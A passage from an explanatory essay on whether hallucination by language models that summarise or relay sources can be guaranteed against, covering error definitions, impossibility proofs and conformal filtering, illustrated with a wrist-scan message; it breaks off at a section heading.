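# Hallucination when language models stand between people and their sources: can reliability be guaranteed?

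## What counts as a hallucination when a model passes on someone else's words

A large language model is a program that generates text, and much of that text restates something a person has already written or said. Models summarise news articles, rewrite emails, translate letters, turn doctors' notes into discharge summaries and answer questions about contracts the user hasn't read. In these uses, the model is an intermediary between a source (a message, document, recording or set of documents) and a reader who may not look at the source. A hallucination in this setting is content in the output that the source contradicts or does not support. Researchers use the words "error" and "guarantee" in several ways, and whether anyone can guarantee that a model won't hallucinate depends on which meanings they use.

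### How a model writes from a source

A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how it generates text. Software joins the instructions, the source and any earlier conversation into one sequence of tokens, the context. From the context, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A decoder then picks either the most probable token or one from a weighted random draw and adds it to the context, and the computation repeats on the longer sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, and no step in the procedure compares the chosen sequence with the source.

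The source therefore affects the output only through the scores. It can make the right words very probable, but softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some chance because an exponential is never zero, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out. Many decoders discard the least probable tokens, but they do this by score, not by whether the source supports the token, and an unsupported word can have the highest score.

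Training also affects the scores, because what a model has learned about the world can displace the supplied text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways this can happen: components that copy from the context lose the material, or other layers overwrite it with trained knowledge. Recent models mostly follow the text. Four of the five models in that paper followed a single supplied passage between 94% and 100% of the time. In the experiments of *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and output from deliberately false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than output from true data. When a different model judged the output, the gap was three to four times larger. Trained knowledge seems to have a modest effect in these tests, but whether a model follows the text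 is still a matter of probability.

An instruction to stick to the source is simply more context for the model. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, summarise 100 emergency notes with the randomness set to zero. The prompt included "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." Reviewers found additions in 42 of the 100 summaries. Of the 48 additions, 15 filled gaps where names and other details had been blacked out in the researchers' data. A working hospital's notes have no such gaps, so the figure of 42 overstates how often additions would occur there. The other additions included follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged.

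### Faithfulness, factuality and a wrist scan

Suppose a clinic sends a patient this message: "No fracture in the left wrist. Repeat the scan in 10 days if pain persists." A model rewrites it in plain language, and the patient sees only the rewrite. Here are four possible results.

| Summary | Relation to the clinic's message |
|---|---|
| Your left wrist is not broken. If it still hurts in 10 days, have another scan. | Faithful |
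| Your left wrist is not broken. Have another scan in 10 days. | Drops the condition |
| Your left wrist is sprained, not broken. If it still hurts in 10 days, have another scan. | Adds an unsupported detail |
| Your left wrist is broken. If it still hurts in 10 days, have another scan. | Contradicts the message |

An output is faithful if it matches its source and factual if it matches the world. If a radiologist overlooked a hairline crack, a faithful summary of the report is false and one that contradicts it is true, yet only the faithful one does an intermediary's job. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human error labels, counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if the source passage claims that water has a smell. Tests of correctness alone can miss the difference, since a model may ignore the supplied text and still answer correctly, as *Network-based Spatial Context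 Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) observes. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025), which proposes a system where a model carries messages between sender and recipient, adds that most existing remedies for hallucination aim at accuracy about the world.

Researchers define hallucination differently. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy, but note that other researchers treat the source as the "fact", which merges the two. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found no consensus on the definition. They would reserve the word for confident wrong answers, which excludes answers that express doubt. This definition works better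 for quiz questions than for relayed messages, because "Your wrist may be broken" expresses doubt but still misreports what the clinic said.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) divides unfaithful content into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic errors, which bring in material from elsewhere. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) classifies claims as supported, contradicted or undetermined by the evidence. The clinic's first sentence contradicts "broken", while "sprained" is undetermined because the clinic didn't mention sprains.

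Reported hallucination rates depend on whether inaccuracies count. Williams and colleagues used "hallucination" only for fabricated material and "inaccuracy" for information that the note contradicts, and found inaccuracies in 10% of GPT-4's summaries. Both are hallucinations under the definition used here. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians flagged inaccuracy, incorrect information or hallucination in the AI summaries 11 times and used the word "hallucination" once.

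### Errors that invent nothing

Every word of the summary that drops the condition has a basis in the clinic's message, but the instruction is still wrong, because the clinic did not tell a patient whose pain has gone to come back. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, consider paraphrase more prone to hallucination than copying sentences from the source. That seems right, but someone could also make this error by copying the sentence and stopping three words early.

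If the model drops the second sentence, the output is "Your left wrist is not broken." This version passes any test of faithfulness, since the source supports its only claim. It is also the version most likely to hurt someone, because a patient still in pain after 10 days would not know to return. This is an omission, meaning that the output leaves out something in the source that the reader needed. Readers would notice it at once if they had the clinic's message, but the sentence is complete and fluent, so nothing in it shows that anything is missing.

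Omissions are common where clinicians have looked for them. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts; 46 comments concerned missing information and 5 concerned hallucinated or erroneous information. The physicians volunteered these comments, and the tool used a 2023 model that could take in only a few notes at a time, so the ratio is rough. Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of the GPT-4 summaries. A physician on their team scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The averages were all low, but omissions averaged higher (0.67) than fabrications (0.42). Three errors had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse. One was an invented stroke diagnosis for a patient with migraine, one was the omission of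 a stroke alert, and one was the omission of an eye pressure measurement.

An omission is harder to define than an invention. Readers can see an added claim and check it, but Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that identifying a missing one requires a judgement about what belonged in the summary. Most of a source does not belong. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with summaries written by clinicians, and 63.5% of the sentences had no counterpart in the summaries. A model did the labelling, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators. What belongs also depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions arose because the tool used one fixed prompt for both emergency physicians and family doctors, who want different information from a chart.

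Changes of certainty are smaller than omissions but can do as much damage. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives the example of a company that "may acquire" another in the source but "will acquire" it in the summary. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) covers several similar errors, such as presenting a preliminary finding as an established fact. Degree can change too. One physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues noticed that a heart valve narrowing the cardiologist had called "severe" had become "moderate".

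The largest test of this kind of drift is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about a particular group into claims about a whole category, past tense into present, or descriptions into recommendations. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. Summaries contained more broad conclusions when the prompt warned against inaccuracies. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in expert-written summaries of the same medical articles. The tense criterion is strict, since many readers would accept "the drug reduces pain" for "the drug reduced pain", but it was applied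 to the expert summaries too.

Wrong attribution attaches a true statement to the wrong person, thing or cause. *From Tokens to Semantics* describes a hypothetical bank that expanded its share-trading desk in London and opened a bond operation in Frankfurt. A summariser merges the two statements and reports that the bank trades both shares and bonds in both cities. In the simulated records mentioned above, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet done the repeat blood test. A doctor who saw only the summary would have thought the patient was getting sicker.

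### Additions that do no harm

Suppose the model had added "A fracture is a break in a bone" to the faithful summary. That sentence is true and some patients would welcome it, but the clinic's message does not support it. Such additions are a large part of why models are used to rewrite medical texts for lay readers. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies and found that models simplify partly by adding definitions, explanations and analogies. Patients and other lay readers rated the results far easier to understand than the originals. The pooled error rate was 7.2%, and the pooled rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, though the second figure comes from only two studies.

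A strict count, which flags anything absent from the source, treats the definition of a fracture and the invented sprain alike. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used five datasets, including one of science news where the task invited writers to explain technical terms. On that dataset, human summaries scored below the average of five recent models when claims were checked against the source alone, but their scores recovered when claims were checked against outside knowledge. A looser count requires someone to decide which additions are harmless, and *FaithBench* needed separate labels for benign and questionable cases. Even an addition that looks benign, such as "Return if it gets worse", can be harmful if it displaces the clinic's actual instruction.

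The error rate also depends on the unit counted. The summary with the sprain contains roughly three atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately: the wrist is not broken, it is sprained, and the patient should have another scan if it still hurts in 10 days. One of the three is unsupported, so the error rate is 33% by claims and 100% by summaries. The version that omits the second sentence has an error rate of 0% by either measure. Belikova and Rykov warn that scores based on different units are not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

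### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Strictly speaking, a guarantee is a statement about errors that must be true whenever its stated assumptions are true. Someone who asks for a guarantee that the wrist message will arrive intact could want any of four things.

The most demanding guarantee is that no output will ever contain an error, and a single bad summary refutes it. It also requires a definition of error precise enough to decide the cases above, including the missing second sentence, but the field has no such definition.

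A bounded error rate is a guarantee about many uses taken together. If a clinic sends 100,000 messages and at most 1% of the summaries contain an unsupported or contradicted claim, up to 1,000 patients can receive a faulty summary without violating the guarantee. Patients can't tell from the guarantee whether their own summary is faulty. The guarantee also depends on future messages resembling those used to measure the rate.

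With a check on each output, a person or a program tests every summary before release and holds back any that fail. The clinic can then promise that every released summary passed, but that promise is only as reliable as the test. A test that looks for support for each claim should stop the claims "sprained" and "broken", and it would let "Your left wrist is not broken" through.

An accountable process is a promise that a named person will review the output, someone will keep records, and someone will answer for mistakes. In the hospital system that Kahl and colleagues studied, the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on a wrong one. Alabed and colleagues suggest that clinicians approve rewritten reports before patients see them, but concede that the extra work may make this impractical in most radiology departments. Strictly speaking, such a process guarantees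 nothing about errors. It is closer to assurance, which is an argument, backed by tests and monitoring, that a system is reliable enough for a stated use.

There are four main views on which of these anyone can deliver. The first is that nobody can eliminate hallucination from a general-purpose language model, so nobody can keep a promise of no errors. The second is that statistical methods can keep errors below a chosen rate by holding back claims whose support looks weak. The third is that systems can exclude unsupported content by design if they tie each statement to a passage in the source. The fourth is that measured error rates are already low enough for many uses, even without a guarantee.

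## The view that hallucination cannot be eliminated

Mathematical proofs support the view that hallucination cannot be eliminated. Some researchers have proved that every language model fails at some task, and others have proved that a model trained to match its data will misstate rare facts. Journalists and encyclopedia editors have repeated the best-known result as a basic limit of the technology. But the proofs define error differently, and most of them concern a model that answers from memory, whereas a model that stands between a reader and a source has the source in its context.

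### A task that every model fails

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove the most general of these results. They ignore meaning and treat a model as a program that takes in a string of characters and always returns another string. A "ground truth" function f gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. By this definition, a model hallucinates even if it is wrong on only one of infinitely many inputs at each stage, or if its answer is right but worded differently from f's.

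The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of the models, in which each stage of a model's training has its own place because the model changes as it trains. A second list contains every possible input, and a table records what each model returns for each input. Here is the corner of such a table, with single letters standing for whole outputs.

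| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **b** | d | a |
| Model 2 | c | **c** | e |
| Model 3 | a | f | **d** |
| Correct output | c | d | e |

We fill in the bottom row, which gives the correct outputs, last. For each input, we choose a correct output that differs from the bold one on the diagonal, here the next letter of the alphabet. Model 1 is then wrong on input 1, Model 2 on input 2 and Model 3 on input 3. Model 2 gets the other two inputs right, but one error is enough for the argument. The real table has infinitely many models and inputs, and the same rule makes the thousandth model wrong on the thousandth input.

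A stricter rule produces more errors. It requires the correct output for input n to differ from the outputs of Models 1 through n on that input, so the correct output for input 3 can be anything but a, e or d. Model 1 then fails on every input, Model 2 fails on every input from the second onward, and every model fails on infinitely many inputs.

All existing models fit in one such list, so there is a single set of correct answers that every one of them gets at least partly wrong. More data, a larger model or a better prompt only adds another entry to the list. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can't eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers, because the model and its checks together are another program to which the same argument applies.

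The proof chooses the correct outputs based on what the models answer, which is an odd way to define truth. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, illustrates this with a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1, rejects the answer 2 and insists on 3, then insists on 4 once the model has learned to answer 3. The tester also rejects "I don't know". Bowen Xu's other objection, that a question usually has more than one acceptable answer, is easier to meet. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove the result again with a set of acceptable outputs for each input. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, prove it with every output counted as correct except the model's most probable one. So the theorem doesn't require a single right answer,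 but it does require that someone be free to choose which answers are correct after seeing the models.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

The diagonal argument gives no error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive one for base models, which are models that have been through only the first stage of training, where they learn to match the distribution of a large body of text. Their idea is to compare writing with judging. They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Then they set a yes/no test, "is this output valid?" Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model acts as the judge: it accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E|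 is the number of possible errors. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the total probability that the model gives them. The valid texts that the judge rejects make up some share of the training text, and a model that matches its training text puts about the same total probability below the threshold. Little of that probability can belong to valid outputs, because there are only |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must fall on errors. The two shares therefore add up to at most roughly the model's error rate when writing. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

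The first correction term, |V|/|E|, is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the model misjudges 10% of such items, its error rate on birthdays will be at least about 19.5% minus δ. For a yes/no question the term is at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative, though Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple choice. The second term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model assigns to outputs above the threshold and their probability in the training text. Ordinary training drives δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss by rescaling those probabilities.

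Birthdays also follow no pattern, so nobody can work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This lower bound builds on an estimator of Alan Turing's. When many facts appear only once in a body of text, many others of the same kind are probably missing, and the share seen once estimates how much is missing. A calibrated model still gives the missing facts some probability, but it can only guess the dates.

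This bound has correction terms as well. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.9, which leaves nothing of a 20% bound. With 100 million it is about 0.015. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the share seen once, so there isn't much room to raise the bound. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 form of this result, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, becomes empty once the training corpus is large enough relative to the possibilities that it leaves out, and proves further lower bounds to complement it.

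### Limited memory

The obvious remedy is to teach the model to say "I don't know" about anything it hasn't seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask whether a model with limited memory could do that even under ideal conditions. They assume that the training data are perfect and that the model is allowed to treat every claim it hasn't seen as false. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and its only task is to distinguish a set of random facts from a vastly larger set of plausible false claims.

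Guo and Li's main result is a rate-distortion theorem, which relates the amount of storage to the amount of unavoidable error. The minimum storage per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure, in bits, of how different two distributions are) between the confidence scores of facts and those of false claims. They then work out the best use of the storage when misplaced confidence carries a logarithmic penalty. The best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence, but it also gives a fraction q of the false claims exactly that confidence, and gives the other false claims zero. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact. At 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in 1,000 gets the same confidence as a fact, and each further bit halves that fraction.

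No cut-off can remove these false claims, because they have the same scores as the facts. With other ways of scoring, a stricter cut-off removes some, but the model then has to reject more facts or use more memory.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks that had to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, out of about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings. The networks gave some false strings high confidence, as the theorem predicts, and used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li fine-tuned a pretrained model with two billion parameters on 10,000 made-up 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identification numbers), it used 14% to 22% more than the minimum.

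The memory needed for perfect recognition grows without limit only if the number of possible false claims does. For a fixed number of claims it is finite and sometimes modest. For example, an exact list of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number. A database can easily hold such a list, but a language model probably won't, since its training also has to fit grammar, reasoning and everything else into the same parameters.

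### Four properties that conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, locates the problem in the act of combining knowledge. Karpowicz treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some private knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. An ideal auction would have four properties:

- Truthfulness: no part does better by misrepresenting what it knows.
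- Conservation of information: the parts' contributions, counted as payments, sum to zero, so that the answer contains nothing that came from nowhere.
- Revelation of relevant knowledge: every part that knows something useful contributes it.
- Optimality: the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The theorem is that no model can have all four on a "non-trivial" query, one where at least two parts of the model disagree about a relevant fact. The first proof relies on a result from auction theory that only one family of payment rules makes honesty the best strategy for every bidder. Under the rule Karpowicz picks from that family, payments are never negative and are sometimes positive, so they can't always sum to zero. The proof assumes that the parts' knowledge is statistically independent, which Karpowicz concedes is usually too strong an assumption for a neural network.

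A second proof does not assume independence. Suppose two parts of the network give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the network averages them to 0.7. Each probability is scored by its natural logarithm. The two parts' scores average −0.40, but the combined probability of 0.7 scores −0.36, which is better. Karpowicz counts the difference as a violation of conservation.

It is strange to call this hallucination, because in this example the network favours the correct word and the sentence it writes may be fully supported. So the theorem doesn't show that a false sentence must appear. Karpowicz's own illustration is a question about the outcome of trade talks, where the model has only the information that the talks took place and what one side wanted. It could invent a deal, say it has no information, or describe the talks and add that it doesn't have the outcome. Karpowicz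 objects that users may find this last answer irritating, but it would be the right one for most people who rely on an intermediary.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal theorem but prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as anyone likes. The two results can both hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users send the first input on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every input from the 21st onward fails on infinitely many inputs, yet users would see a failure only about once in a million requests.

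Their proof uses a program called a rote memoriser, which stores the training examples, returns the stored answer when it recognises an input, and otherwise returns an empty string. With enough correct examples from the same distribution as future inputs, the chance of meeting an unstored input falls below any chosen level. But the number required is impractically large because it grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. The clinic's message about the wrist has 75 characters, and 26 letters and a space can form more than 10¹⁰⁷ strings of that length. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose the memoriser as a practical method. They show that without assumptions about language, any such proof needs huge amounts of data. They also use the memoriser to argue that if a deployed model errs often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal theorem. That seems right, and it removes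 the most common reason for quoting the theorem against real products.

Hallucinations can't be made rare in every setting. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers a program that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings in that language. For some collections of candidate languages, no program can keep its error rate below 100%. Those collections are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include every language in them. For every countable collection, some program makes only finitely many errors.

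Bowen Xu argues against a different assumption, that future inputs resemble past ones. In Xu's view, errors of memory, where a model contradicts something in its training data, can be corrected, but errors of generalisation, where it wrongly extends what it has learned to a new case, are inevitable in an "open world", where tasks and conditions have no fixed limits. The example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. A second model trained to catch errors doesn't solve the problem, because it also has to generalise to new cases.

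This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. If the future can differ from the past in any way at all, nobody can promise that a model will be right about it, but it doesn't follow that the model will be wrong. Bowen Xu also grants that errors can become rare or negligible when the task and conditions are narrow enough, and relaying messages within one clinic is much narrower than the general intelligence the paper is about.

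Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated, which makes δ large. Later training can also make a model less calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues think that errors persist in finished models partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They repeat that argument in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

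Xu and colleagues make the same concession, since a model that never answers never hallucinates. How much refusing helps depends on whether a model can identify the questions it can answer correctly. The database can, because it stores its answers exactly. If Guo and Li are right, a model with limited memory can't always do this, and will either accept some falsehoods or refuse some questions it could have answered. Refusal can also do harm when the model is an intermediary, because a summary that leaves out everything doubtful may leave out the instruction to come back in 10 days.

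### When the model has the source

For an intermediary, the correct output is any text that the source supports and that meets the reader's need, rather than the value of an arbitrary function. This matters most for the diagonal argument, which works only if someone can choose the correct outputs after seeing the models. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged never makes an error at copying, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. The diagonal argument still finds a task at which the program fails, such as returning a text that differs from the source, but that isn't the task the program is meant to do. So the theorem excludes a guarantee that one model will perform every task correctly, but not a guarantee for one restricted task.

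Copying is too easy a task to show much about summaries. A program that returns only the first sentence of each message also adds nothing, but it would omit the clinic's advice about a repeat scan. The diagonal theorem doesn't rule out a useful summariser that never adds or omits anything important, and it can't be applied to that question until someone defines "important" precisely enough to serve as f.

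Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from somewhere other than training examples, such as a database. That is true if the database is sure to contain the right answer. Otherwise, a retrieved document is just a longer input, and the theorem still applies to programs that read longer inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that a model has a hallucination rate of zero if it consults an oracle, meaning an outside source that is always right, and repeats the oracle's answer word for word. They offer this as a theory of why retrieval grounding works, but their proof doesn't cover real retrieval, which can return a wrong or irrelevant document that the model then uses to write new sentences.

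*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, argues the opposite, that errors of faithfulness are themselves inevitable. It reasons first that some statements are undecidable, meaning that no fixed set of rules can settle whether they are true. But an intermediary can report that a paper claims to prove a theorem without knowing whether the theorem is true, just as it can pass on a radiologist's finding without looking at the scan. The survey also reasons that no program can classify every user's intention correctly. Users do ask ambiguous questions, and a model that misreads one may give a bad answer from a good source. But undecidability only rules out a single program that handles every possible case. It doesn't show that a program must fail on the requests that one clinic's patients send.

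The bounds on memorised facts also matter much less when the model works from a source. The date of a patient's next appointment may appear nowhere in the training data, but the model doesn't need to remember it if it is in the letter. Guo and Li say that the memory budget is no longer the limit when a model can draw on outside documents. The bounds apply again whenever the model goes beyond the source to explain a term, expand an abbreviation or fill a gap. Alabed and colleagues found such explanations in simplified radiology reports. A definition of "fracture" is safe, since the training data contain it thousands of times. An abbreviation that one hospital uses is riskier because its meaning, like a stranger's birthday, may appear there rarely or never.

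The general bound of Kalai and colleagues applies in principle, because they prove it for models that respond to prompts, and a prompt can include a source. If "valid" means faithful to that source, a base model whose probabilities don't separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones would have to write some unfaithful ones. It is difficult to calculate how many, because with prompts the first correction term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A long report has an enormous number of faithful summaries, and a short message may have far fewer plausible wrong ones, so the term can exceed 1 and make the bound uninformative. Someone could apply the bound separately to sources of similar length, but it would still describe base models, and the models in most products have had further training.

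Karpowicz's theorem may also apply to an intermediary, since what a model learned in training can conflict with the text it is given. But the theorem rules out a particular balance of contributions inside the network, and a model could violate that balance in every sentence and still summarize the text faithfully.

### Where errors still come from

A model that has the source may still be unfaithful to it. Some errors occur because the model is not good enough at the task. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, but the model received the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted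 reliably.

The paper's other example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time on this pair. Current models take in whole documents, but they may still fail to connect a rule on page 2 of a contract with an exception on page 40. No theorem sets a minimum rate for such failures, and a better model should have fewer of them.

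Unfamiliar inputs are harder to deal with, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because the question is unlike most of their training data. For an intermediary, the equivalent might be a badly scanned form or a note in a department's private shorthand. This is the part of the open-world argument that applies to a model with the source, because messages can be written in new ways even though the rule "say only what the source supports" stays the same.

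The last cause is difficult inference. A reader may ask whether an insurance policy covers a particular loss when no single sentence in the policy gives the answer, so the model must infer it from the text. Xu and colleagues list this kind of problem among the tasks on which models are bound to fail. For statements built from "and", "or" and "not", no known method quickly decides in every case whether one follows from another, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Once the statements can also include "all" and "some", no program can decide every case, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and most questions about a policy need only a few steps. When a question needs many, the model can decline to answer or quote the relevant clauses and leave the inference to the reader, though the reader may have turned to the model because the clauses were too hard to follow.

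## The view that errors can be kept below a stated rate

The second view is that even if nobody can eliminate hallucination, statistical methods can already guarantee that it affects no more than a stated share of messages, such as one in ten or one in a hundred. The main method is conformal prediction, which predates language models and attaches an error rate to the output of any predictive program. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted it in 2024 to filter the claims in a language model's output, and much of the work since then builds on their version. In theory, it can be set up with a hundred labelled examples and no access to the model's internals.

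### Filtering claims by score

Conformal filtering takes a finished output and removes the claims that look weakest:

1. A language model splits the output into atomic claims.
2. A scorer, which can be another language model or a smaller program, rates how well the source supports each claim.
3. The filter deletes every claim that doesn't score above a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

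The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of past outputs in which people or a trusted model have labelled every claim as correct or wrong. For each output, the operator finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all its wrong claims. This is the highest score among its wrong claims, or the lowest possible score if it has none.

Suppose a clinic has 100 labelled outputs and wants every kept claim to be correct in at least 90% of its messages. The share of faulty messages it will tolerate, written α, is then 0.1. It sorts the 100 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

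⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91,

where n is the number of examples and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 91st score is 0.70, that is the threshold. Here is what the filter would do to the summary with the invented sprain, using made-up scores. The last column shows a stricter threshold.

| Claim in the summary | Score | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your left wrist is not broken. | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
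| Your left wrist is sprained. | 0.60 | Delete | Delete |
| If it still hurts in 10 days, have another scan. | 0.80 | Keep | Delete |

The guarantee is

P(every kept claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, give a short proof. A filtered message is free of wrong claims exactly when its most convincing wrong claim scores no higher than the threshold. Suppose that score is ranked from lowest to highest with the 100 scores from the calibration set. If the new message comes from the same pool as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places. It is no higher than the threshold if it lands in one of the first 91, so the probability is 91/101, or 90.1%. The assumption about the pool is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling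 the old and new cases would not change the statistics.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random. But a bad scorer gives high scores to some false claims, which raises the threshold, so the filter deletes more true claims. With n labelled examples in the calibration set, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1) unless the filter deletes everything. Guaranteeing at most one faulty message in 1,000 therefore takes at least 999 labelled examples.

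The filter deletes nothing when the model already meets the target error rate. For example, if 91 of the 100 calibration outputs contain no wrong claim, the threshold drops to the bottom of the scale and every claim is kept. The filter causes problems when the operator wants a much lower error rate than the model achieves by itself.

### What the 90% covers

The guarantee holds on average over messages, so the filter can do badly on one kind of message if it does well on another. Rubashevskii and colleagues had Gemma-3 12B write about subjects in eight categories and set a target of 80% of filtered texts being entirely correct. The filter met the target almost exactly overall, but the rate was 88% for films and only 65% for artworks. A clinic that sends mostly routine messages and a few complicated ones could have the same problem, and messages to patients with complicated conditions would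 contain errors more often.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, but a clinic would normally calibrate only once. If its 100 examples happen to contain few convincing errors, the threshold will be too low for every later message. With α = 0.1 and no tied scores, about 45% of 100-example calibration sets give a long-run rate below 90%, and about 5% give a rate below 85%.

An empty answer counts as correct, because "every kept claim is correct" is true when the filter has kept no claims. If the filter returns nothing for 40 of 100 messages and leaves an error in 10 of the other 60, it meets the 90% target, but one in six of the messages that contain any text has an error. An answer can also count as correct after the filter has deleted something important. At the stricter threshold in the table, the patient would read only "Your left wrist is not broken", which satisfies the guarantee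 but leaves out the advice to come back.

The guarantee applies to the list of kept claims, but in the last step of the procedure a language model turns that list into the text the reader sees. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that using a model to repair the filtered text brings back the risk of fabrication. The model might, for instance, join two correct claims with a "because" that the source doesn't support. Showing the reader the bare list avoids this but defeats part of the purpose of a plain-language summary.

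### Tests with a source in the prompt

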